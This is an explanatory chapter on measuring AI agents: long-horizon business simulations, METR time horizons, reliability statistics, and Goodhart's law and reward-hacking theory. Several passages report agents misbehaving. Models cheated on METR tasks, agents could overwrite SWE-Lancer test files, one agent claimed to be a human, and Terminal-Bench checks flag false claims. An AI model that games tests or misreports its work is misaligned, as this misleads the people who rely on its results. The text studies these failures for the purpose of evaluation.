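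Several agents got better at particular things, such as pricing or avoiding waste. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, spent most of its additional gross profit on storage and visits to restock the machines. GLM-5.3-Flash made four impossible stock allocations on day 163, corrected them when the simulator rejected them, and made the same four again on day 168. Weather, holidays and the stock on hand also changed over the run, so the slower growth doesn't prove that the agents' decisions got worse.

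All 15 runs made a profit, but only GPT-6.1 Sol beat a simple rule-based program that used standard formulas for ordering stock. Without that comparison, a reader might have taken a profit over 180 days as a sign of good management.

### Shops with real customers

A simulation can run a year of business in hours or days, but simulated customers do only what the designers thought of. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It found suppliers for unusual requests without much trouble, but it lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. At one point it also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire" the agent to run such a business.

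A second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, went better. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* credits newer models and tools with making the shop profitable, though people could still manipulate the agent and it ran into legal problems. Because Anthropic changed the model and the tools together, we can't tell how much each helped. In a separate trial that December at the Wall Street Journal, an agent with $1,000 ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

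These trials are better for finding new kinds of failure than for ranking models. *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) records that Andon Labs had seven machines in real offices by that month, with total sales of a little over $14,000, or about $2,000 per machine. Each machine had different customers. But Andon Labs got the idea for the dishonest suppliers and late deliveries in its second simulation from these trials, and there it can test every model under the same conditions.

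### Code that someone has to change later

Software has the same problem of delayed effects. Unit tests check a change on the day the agent submits it, but a company may keep modifying the code for ten years.

Suppose a shop's website has to apply a new discount. Agent X spends one hour copying the rule into 12 places in the code. Agent Y spends two hours putting it in a single place. Both versions pass the tests, and X was faster. Then the shop changes the discount. Finding and editing all 12 copies of X's rule takes two hours, while updating Y's version takes 20 minutes.

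| Total hours of work | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| After the first version | 1 | 2 |
| After one change | 3 | 2⅓ |
| After five changes | 11 | 3⅔ |

A benchmark that resets the code after each task would rank X first every time. To detect the difference, an evaluator can reveal the requirements one at a time and make the agent add each new feature to its own earlier code. The evaluator should then rerun the old tests along with the new ones, since an agent that patches messy code may break something that used to work. The evaluator should also record the time and cost of each step, because an agent might pass every test while taking longer and longer.

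Another option is to give the finished code to programmers who haven't seen it, without telling them who wrote it, and time how long they take to make the next change. This is slower and more expensive, but it measures the programmers' time that the company will have to pay for. It also avoids a weakness of the first method, where an agent that reads its own tangled code well could score highly even if nobody else can follow the code.

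In both cases the evaluator has to decide which changes to ask for. If the shop never changes its discount, Y wasted an hour. Code that allows for every conceivable change is often harder to work with than code written for the present, so a fair test would use the kinds of change that similar projects went through.

### The costs of waiting

Long evaluations are expensive. A run of Vending-Bench 2 costs $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol, $476 with Opus 5.5 and $810 with Astra. Evaluators therefore run each model only a few times (three in AutoVend, five or six in Vending-Bench 2), although results can vary a lot from run to run. In AutoVend, the standard deviation of Kimi K3's final assets was 46% of the average.

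With so few runs, a small difference between agents is weak evidence that one is better. Suppose two agents have true averages of $10,000 and $11,000, each with a standard deviation of $2,000 across runs. An evaluator would need 32 runs of each agent for the $1,000 gap to be twice its standard error, which would cost about $30,000 at $476 a run. The same money would buy many more runs of a short task, which is a good reason to use short tasks when nothing important happens later in a long one.

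A year-long trial of a real shop takes a year however much anyone spends on it, and the developer will probably have replaced the model by then. The best Grok model's score on Vending-Bench 2 has risen by about $930 a month since Grok 4.1 Fast, so the trial's results might describe a model far behind its successors.

A final balance also doesn't show which decisions produced it, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem. A run of Vending-Bench 2 contains 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and a poor result in December may be due to a supplier the agent chose in February. The problem is worse in training, where the developer has to work out which of those thousands of steps to reinforce.

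Scoring intermediate steps instead can give misleading results. The table shows two of the agents in AutoVend and the rule-based program.

| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Rule-based program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock wasted | 0.60% | 0.16% | 0.17% |
| Estimated profit lost through pricing, yuan per machine per day | 30.18 | 1.32 | 4.32 |
| Average share of shelf space filled | 89% | 32% | 65% |
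| Final assets, thousand yuan | 309 | 103 | 211 |

Claude wasted the least stock and priced what it had almost perfectly, yet it made much less money than the other two. It kept its machines two thirds empty, which left it little stock to waste or misprice. A developer who trained agents on waste and pricing alone might end up with agents that keep their machines mostly empty.

A quicker approach is to use a short test but check it against a few long ones. If a team has run five agents for a full simulated year, it can compare their balances after 30, 60 and 90 days to find the earliest point at which their ranking matches the final one. For agents F and S, that would have been the fourth hour. The team can then stop most later runs at that point and continue a few to the end, in case a new agent does well early and then falls behind.

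## How long a task can an agent complete, and how reliably?

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed a way to measure how long a task an agent can complete. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do the task.

The hours measure how long a task takes a person, so they don't show how long the agent can run on its own. An agent with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes, or spend a day on it and fail. The horizon also applies only to the kind of task METR tested, mostly programming. Readers often forget this. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people share the chart online to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers.

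### From success rates to hours

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first estimates how long a human expert takes to complete each task, then runs the agent on the same tasks and records which attempts succeed. Agents usually succeed on most of the short tasks and fail most of the long ones. METR fits a logistic curve to these results, with the agent's chance of success falling smoothly from nearly 100% to nearly 0% as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%.

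If t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and b is the steepness of the curve, then:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

When the task's length t equals h, the probability of success is one half. Each doubling of the length reduces the odds of success by the same proportion, whether the task grows from one minute to two or from four hours to eight.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) on METR's original tasks but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. If the odds of success on a task of t minutes are (289 / t)^b, then (289 / 27)^b = 4, because an 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1. This makes b about 0.585. The odds on a one-hour task are then (289 / 60)^0.585, or about 2.5 to 1, so the model should succeed about 71% of the time.

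The same formula gives the longest task for any other success rate.

| Required success rate | Longest task for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes |
| 95% | 2 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds |

The last three rows extend the curve beyond the two published figures and are probably too pessimistic, since METR (2025) reported that models of the time succeeded on almost all very short tasks. Still, a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised cares more about the lower rows than the first.

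Agents can also rank differently depending on the success rate required. The Decoder notes that Opus 4.5 set a record for task length at a 50% success rate, but at 80% its task length was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. Its improvement was mostly on long tasks, where it still failed often.

### How precise are the hours?

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the time horizons of several models. GPT-4, from March 2023, could complete tasks that took a programmer about 4 minutes. OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026.

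The last figure is much less certain than the others. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. To find where an agent's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs tasks on both sides of that point, and Opus 4.6 could already do some of the hardest tasks METR had. METR also had few long tasks, and had often guessed how long they would take a person instead of timing anyone.

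METR had tried to prevent this. Most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In January, about a week before Opus 4.6 came out, METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that took at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

The uncertainty makes it hard to tell whether progress has sped up. In the 14 months between o1 and Opus 4.6, the estimated horizon rose from 40 minutes to 12 hours, doubling every 3.4 months. But METR's data are also consistent with a horizon for Opus 4.6 of 5.3 hours, which would mean a doubling time of 4.7 months, or 66 hours, which would mean 2.1 months.

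The human times are uncertain too. METR averages the times of the people who succeeded at a task and treats the result as exact. Suppose three programmers attempt a task: one finishes in 2 hours, another finishes in 3, and the third gives up after 8. The task counts as taking about two and a half hours, although the third attempt suggests it is harder than that.

ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A larger worry is that METR's testers might all be faster or slower than typical programmers. If the testers as a group differed from typical programmers by as much as individual testers usually differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of five hours could be anything from about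 two hours to eleven and a half.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, so are all the horizons, and the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays the same. The trend would be wrong if the error grew with the length of the task. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best programmers, those tasks would seem shorter than they are, and recent models' horizons would be too low. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

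Even exact human times might be a poor scale for AI progress. METR assumes that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time the time a human needs doubles. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption and estimated the difficulty of each task length from the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

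Much of the rise from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 40 for o1 was within this easy stretch, so it probably represents less progress than it appears to on the chart. Later models had to improve on tasks longer than 30 minutes, where each doubling represents more progress. Fithian recommends publishing horizons alongside plots of how well the time humans need for a task predicts its difficulty for AI, especially as METR adds longer tasks.

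### Counting runs in which the agent cheated

In June 2026, METR calculated three different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted runs in which the model had cheated. The horizon was 11.3 hours if those runs counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes.

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. METR did not consider the June figures robust.

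Each of the three ways to count a cheating run can mislead. Counting it as a success can make an agent seem able to do work it has never done. Counting it as a failure gives the agent no credit for a task it could have completed honestly. Leaving it out assumes that the agent would have done about as well on that task as on others of similar length, which is doubtful if agents cheat mostly on tasks they find hard. The lowest figure, which counts cheating runs as failures, seems the best guide to how much usable work an agent delivers, since faked work has to be redone.

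### METR's update of November 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports results from TH2, METR's new set of tasks. It estimates that horizons double every 3.6 months, which would make them about ten times longer each year. TH2 includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the old set, as well as more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

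Models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. In one, they designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Both tasks resemble parts of AI research that a program can't check.

The models are still improving at designing evaluations. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and those of a year ago "clearly below" it. This seems to conflict with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can meet METR's bar without being useful. METR's Matt Putz expects trends to remain difficult to establish for work that is hard to verify.

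Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a similar pattern in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*. Progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. AI companies can easily use these fields for training because they can check answers automatically. Epoch warns that AI may not have improved as quickly at other kinds of work.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the work of Epoch's staff, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two models on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, which combines scores from many benchmarks. An employee's standard is harder to meet than a passing grade on a test, so this result doesn't contradict the long time horizons, but it limits what one can infer from them.

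### Real tasks inside AI companies

The writer Ramez Naam believes that the time horizon badly overstates what agents can do at work. His November 2026 essay, *The Real World vs the Graphs*, compares forecasts with data that Google and OpenAI have released about their own use of agents. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools.

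Forecasters who estimate the same models' 80% horizons from benchmark scores get figures 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. These estimates, which aren't METR's own measurements, rely on a rule of thumb that each five-point rise on Epoch's index doubles the 80% horizon. Some of the gap may come from extending that rule too far. The longest 80% horizon in Naam's version of METR's chart is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026.

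METR's testers were skilled programmers who didn't necessarily know the code or field in question. A specialist might be up to ten times faster, so a task that took a tester five hours might take a company's own engineer half an hour. Even if the testers' unfamiliarity explained a tenfold difference, the forecasts would still be three to four times too high.

Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This argument depends a great deal on the choice of 80%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for two lengths of research task:

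| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

One can fit a curve like METR's to each month's pair of figures, using the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale. The March curve crosses 80% success at about 13 minutes and 50% at about 51 minutes. The October curve crosses 80% at about 16 minutes and 50% at 2 hours 13 minutes. The 80% horizon barely changed in those seven months, but the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's chart.

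This calculation is rough, especially at 80%, where the curve extends to tasks far shorter than those in the table. But it shows how Naam and the forecasters can both be partly right. OpenAI's agents got much better at long tasks, but a researcher who needs them to succeed four times out of five could still give them only short ones.

An agent's success rate depends on the kind of work as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that required code for running finished models. If researchers started asking for more of that code, the average success rate would fall even if the agents were no worse. People may also give agents harder work as they come to trust them, which would hide some of the agents' improvement.

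Naam's figures are a better guide than METR's to how much unsupervised work an AI company can expect from an agent today, but METR's are better for comparing models because every model attempts the same tasks.

### Compounding errors

METR's 2025 announcement suggests that agents may fail at long tasks because they have more trouble stringing many actions together than carrying out any one of them. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is p^n. For 100 steps, that chance is about 37% if p is 99% and about 90% if p is 99.9%.

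Small improvements in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of task an agent can complete. An agent that gets 99.3% of steps right has about an even chance of finishing 100 steps. If it halves its error rate, to about 0.35%, it has about an even chance of finishing 200.

Opus 4.5's results don't fit this model well. Suppose mistakes were equally likely in each minute's worth of human work and none could be undone. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a 289-minute task would then have a 71% chance of completing one half as long, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. The table compares this prediction with METR's logistic curve.

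| Length of task | Constant error rate | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 87% | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 3% | 28% |

A constant error rate would put the 80% horizon at about 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes. The agent fails more often on short tasks than a constant error rate predicts and, if the curve holds for very long tasks, succeeds more often on those. The 28% is only a rough estimate because METR had few very long tasks.

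One explanation is that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. An agent may fail a 20-minute task because it lacks a particular skill, yet complete a 10-hour task made up of familiar steps. Length also has little effect on whether an agent misreads the request at the first step, and an agent that does will fail however carefully it carries out the rest.

Agents can also notice and correct their own mistakes. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of steps but fixes nine out of ten of these mistakes before they do harm. Only one step in 1,000 then leaves an uncorrected mistake, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. If the agent fixes only half its mistakes, the chance is 61%.

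Correction works best when the environment reveals a mistake and the agent can undo it. If a programmer's tests fail, for example, the agent can change the code back. An agent that emails a confidential file to the wrong customer may notice at once, but it can't get the file back. Mistakes can also lead to further mistakes, as they did for the vending-machine agent that ended up writing to the FBI. When that happens, p^n may be too optimistic.

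### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose a company gives an agent the same task every working day and it succeeds 80% of the time. If the attempts are independent, its chance of getting through a five-day week without a failure is only 0.8^5, or about 33%. The probability of succeeding in all of k attempts at the same task is called pass^k ("pass hat k"). A looser measure, usually written pass@k, is the probability of succeeding in at least one of k attempts, which here is 1 − 0.2^5, or over 99.9%.

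| Attempts | At least one success | Success every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 96% | 64% |
| 5 | Over 99.9% | 33% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 11% |

Pass@k is useful when someone can tell which attempt worked and discard the rest. A mathematician who asks for five proofs and has a program check them needs only one to be valid. But a customer who wants a refund gets only one conversation with the agent. Pass^k is the better measure for customer service, because a company wants every customer with the same request to get the right result.

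Evaluators have to calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results, rather than raise the average success rate to the power k. Suppose agent P succeeds 80% of the time on each of ten tasks, while agent Q always succeeds on eight of them and always fails the other two. Both have an average success rate of 80%.

| | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| At least one success in five | Over 99.9% | 80% |
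| Success in all five | 33% | 80% |

Raising the average to the fifth power gives 33% for both agents, which is far too low for Q. This method always gives too low a figure unless every task has the same success rate. Q is also much easier to work with, because its owner can give the two tasks it can't do to a person and rely on the agent for the rest, whereas P might fail any of the ten tasks on any day.

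In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts in AA-AnalystAgent, a benchmark that uses real spreadsheets and reports, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The model's average on a single attempt could be from 62.5%, if it always failed the remaining questions, to about 91%, if it were equally likely to fail any question. A reader would also need that average to know whether the model's failures were predictable.

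It is also easy to overestimate pass^k from a few runs. Suppose an agent passes a task four times out of five and the evaluator wants pass^2. Squaring 80% gives 64%, but only six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so 60% is a better estimate. Squaring the observed rate overestimates pass^2 on average because a lucky sample raises the result more than an equally unlucky one lowers it. The difference shrinks as the number of runs grows.

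### How much scores vary between runs

Most published benchmark scores come from one or a few attempts per task. According to Sediqin and colleagues, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found in 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified that an agent's score could vary by up to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was chosen. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend pass^k as a pessimistic estimate of what an agent can do.

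Chance alone can produce differences of nearly that size. If an agent had an 80% chance of passing each of the 500 tasks, its score would have a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and two full runs could easily differ by 4 or 5. The scores would vary less if the agent always passed some tasks and always failed others. Companies often announce new models with leads of two or three points, which could easily be luck.

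Sediqin and colleagues measured instability directly by running every agent set-up five times on each of 108 professional tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long assignments. They sorted each score into a pass, partial or fail band. Depending on the agent, between 18% and 46% of the tasks changed band between runs. The researchers left out runs that failed for reasons outside the agent's control, such as a crashed computer or exhausted credit.

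Staying in one band is a demanding test. An agent that passes a task 95% of the time still has a 23% chance of failing at least once in five runs, which would make its result count as unstable. With more runs, more tasks would look unstable even if the agent stayed the same. Moving between pass and partial credit may also matter less to a user than moving between pass and fail.

Sediqin and colleagues therefore also describe a way to measure how much of the variation in scores is noise. They divide the variation into differences between tasks and differences between repeated runs of the same task. If an agent always passes half its tasks and always fails the rest, all the variation is between tasks. If another agent has a 50% chance of passing each task, all the variation is between runs. Both agents would score about 50%, but only the first agent's results would show which tasks it can do.

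A smaller test used Terminal-Bench, whose tasks involve working at a computer's command line. Only 42.2% of 180 recorded passes cleared every check. The checks covered instability, faulty grading, unearned results and false claims, and instability was the main reason for failing. Reliability can also be tested by changing the conditions slightly between attempts. ReliabilityBench (Gupta, 2026), which Sediqin and colleagues cite, does this as well as repeating the same task.

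Showing that an agent is highly reliable takes many more than five runs. An agent with a true success rate of only 55% has a 5% chance of passing five times in a row. To rule out a success rate below 99% with 95% confidence, an evaluator would need about 300 runs without a failure. Each run of Vending-Bench 2 with Opus 5.5 costs $476, so 300 runs would cost more than $140,000.

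## Why does a measure stop tracking what was wanted once it is optimised?

A measure may be a good guide to an agent's work while nobody is trying to raise the score, then become a poor one once developers select or train agents for high scores. A few hundred runs can show that an agent reliably gets a high score, but not that the score is still a good guide to its work.

People noticed this in institutions long before there were AI agents. The psychologist Donald Campbell, whose work on the subject goes back to 1969, warned that the more people rely on a number for social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart argued in an article on monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it to control the economy. The same year, Steven Kerr's paper "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B"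 described organisations such as universities, which hope for good teaching but mostly reward published research. The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," was written by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

Strathern's sentence is memorable, but measures fail in different ways and some of the failures are much worse than others.

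### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

The mildest form of this failure is called regressional. Selecting for a high score on an imperfect proxy also selects for errors in the proxy. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of a coding agent on 500 tasks, and every version has a true success rate of 80%. The best version will score about 83% by luck alone. The company will probably choose that version, then find that it works no better than the others.

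Extremal failures happen when selection pushes a system into a range where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest man on record, at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. A research agent's reports might be better when they cite 20 sources than when they cite 5, but if its developer trains it to cite as many as possible, it may produce reports with 400 sources that nobody has time to check. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal failures to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply outside the familiar range.

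In the causal case, someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Software with many tests may have fewer bugs because careful programmers write more tests and also make fewer mistakes. An agent told to increase the number of tests could add 1,000 trivial ones without removing any bugs. Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest example is a teacher who changes the grades. Agents that could overwrite SWE-Lancer's test files could likewise have changed their own results.

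In an adversarial failure, someone with a different goal reacts to the measure. If a shopping agent chooses products by their number of five-star reviews, sellers have a reason to buy reviews. Manheim and Garrabrant also discuss the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras. In the story, people bred cobras to collect the bounty, much as the textbook's vacuum cleaner brings in dirt.

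An agent's cheating counts as causal if one sees the agent as only the developer's tool, because the developer has then intervened on the wrong variable, and as adversarial if one sees the agent as having goals of its own. Developers can often describe and fix the fault without settling which view is right.

### How much of a high score is error?

The regressional case can be worked out exactly. Let G be the true value of an agent's output, X the error in the grader's score, and M = G + X the score. Suppose G and X are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. What is the expected true value of an output that scores 4?

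A score of 4 could come from 4 points of quality and no error, 2 points of each, or no quality and 4 points of error. The probability density of a standard normal variable at z is proportional to exp(−z²/2), so the density of a combination of quality G and error X is proportional to exp(−(G² + X²)/2). The sum of squares is 16 for a split of 4 and 0, 10 for 3 and 1, and 8 for 2 and 2. The even split is therefore the most likely, about 55 times as likely as 4 points of pure quality. Because quality and error are interchangeable in this example, the average quality at this score is also 2.

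If the variances differ, the expected true value is:

expected G = M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X))

The next table keeps the variance of the true value at 1 and the score at 4.

| Variance of the error | Expected true value |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.4 |

When errors are normal and independent of the true value, the output with the highest score is still the best choice, even if the errors are large. If the true value and the error have equal variances, a score of 8 predicts a true value of 4, while a score of 4 predicts only 2. Optimisation can therefore be disappointing but not harmful, and a buyer should discount the score but needn't ignore it.

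### When rare errors are enormous

The result changes if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a very large value falls more slowly than any exponential. Financial returns are a common example. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider what happens when someone keeps only the outputs that score above a rising threshold. They assume that the heavy-tailed error is independent of the true value, that its tail is much heavier than the true value's, and that the true value has a finite average. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the remaining outputs approaches the average of all outputs.

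A grader with a bug shows why. Suppose true value is normally distributed, as before, and the grader measures it perfectly except for adding 10 points to one output in 10,000, regardless of quality.

| Minimum score | Share of survivors with the bug | Average true value | Average without the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 7% | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 76% | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 99.7% | 0.01 | 5.2 |

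The bug affects only one in 10,000 outputs, so a developer who checked the grader on ordinary outputs would almost never see it. Selecting outputs by score works well up to a score of 3. At 5, nearly every selected output is of average quality and happened to trigger the bug, because outputs good enough to earn that score are far rarer than one in 10,000.

This bug isn't strictly heavy-tailed because it never adds more than 10 points. If the threshold rose to 12, the survivors would need some true value as well as the bug's points, so their true value would go up again. With a heavy tail, larger errors are always possible, so true value never recovers, however high the threshold.

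Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is independent and its tail is light enough, selecting harder keeps raising the average true value, without limit if the true value has no upper bound. Whether a proxy remains useful under strong selection can therefore depend on errors too rare to appear in an ordinary test.

### What the measure leaves out

Even a measure that captures one part of a job without random error can leave out the rest. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in a 1991 paper on employment contracts. In their model, a worker has several tasks, but the employer can measure only some of them. If the employer pays more for the measured tasks, the worker moves effort to them from the others. When the unmeasured tasks matter enough, a fixed wage can be better than performance pay.

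Their result depends on work at one task making work at another harder. A teacher paid by test results may spend less time encouraging curiosity, but one with plenty of spare time and energy could raise scores and still encourage it. The case for a fixed wage is also stronger if the worker will do a reasonable amount without a bonus.

Similarly, suppose a coding agent has 100 minutes to divide between fixing bugs and making the code readable. The value of each activity is the square root of the minutes spent on it, so the first few minutes of each are worth the most. The developer scores only the bug fixes.

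| | Minutes on bugs | Minutes on readability | Measured score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 20 | 20 | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| After using the idle time | 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| After full optimisation | 100 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

At first, training the agent for a higher score improves its work because the agent starts using the 60 minutes it had been wasting. Once it is using all of them, it can raise its score only by spending less time on readability. The score then rises by another 1.1 points while the true value falls by 3.4. Splitting the time evenly would have given a true value of 14.1.

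In 2020, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a stronger version. As *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) summarises it, optimising a proxy that omits some of the features that matter can make the true value arbitrarily low. The proof assumes diminishing returns, as in the table, and that each further gain on the measured features takes more away from the others. The loss in the coding example stops at 3.4 points because the agent can't spend less than zero minutes on readability. If it could keep making the code less readable to gain another fraction of a point, the loss would keep growing.

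### How rarely can one reward replace another?

Skalse and colleagues ask when a designer can be certain that raising the proxy reward will never reduce the true reward. They call two reward functions "hackable" if the functions rank at least one pair of policies (ways of behaving) in opposite orders, and "unhackable" otherwise.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom but nothing for the kitchen, it never ranks one set of clean rooms above another that the owner prefers. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, although the owner prefers the bedroom and kitchen.

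A small change in the true values can determine whether a proxy is safe. Suppose the proxy gives 1 point for every room. This is safe if the attic is really worth 1 point, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy wrongly ranks the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen alone.

Even the safe proxies fail if the robot can act at random. One of them ignores the kitchen. A policy that always cleans only the attic scores 1 point on both that proxy and the true measure. A policy that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the bedroom 90% of the time, scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true measure. The first policy scores higher on the proxy, although the second is almost twice as good.

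Skalse and colleagues call a true reward and its proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. They prove that, when every possible random policy is allowed, this holds only if the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them is constant and so gives the agent nothing to optimise. The problem remains even if only policies that score well on the proxy are considered. With a finite set of policies, however, useful unhackable pairs always exist.

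This result is about guarantees, not how often proxies fail. A proxy counts as hackable if a bad exchange is possible, even if no training process would ever make it. A proxy that agrees with the true reward on 999,999 comparisons out of a million is still hackable. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative and suggest studying when a hackable proxy is safe in practice.

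### The reward-model experiment

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures what happens as optimisation against a reward model continues. Developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. A chatbot's developer can use these predictions as a reward because asking people about every answer would cost too much.

Asking people for the true score at every stage would also have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold standard". It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. Then they optimised a language model's answers for the proxy's score and checked how the gold model scored them.

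They optimised the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model so that its answers get higher proxy scores. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

To measure the amount of optimisation, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, here the optimised model's answers from the original model's. If d is the square root of this divergence, these curves fit the gold scores:

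best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The coefficient α describes the early gains and β how quickly they disappear. For best-of-n, the score peaks at d = α / 2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The divergence can be calculated from n alone, as log n − (n − 1) / n. With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve gives these scores:

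| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.0 | 0 |

Ten answers provide most of the benefit here, and going from 148 to 60,000 answers loses a third of it. The real coefficients depended on the proxy. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, and more training data improved the gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies learned hardly anything.

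Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then used it to successfully predict the results for up to 60,000. This was an unusually good test, and it provides much stronger evidence than choosing a curve after all the results were in.

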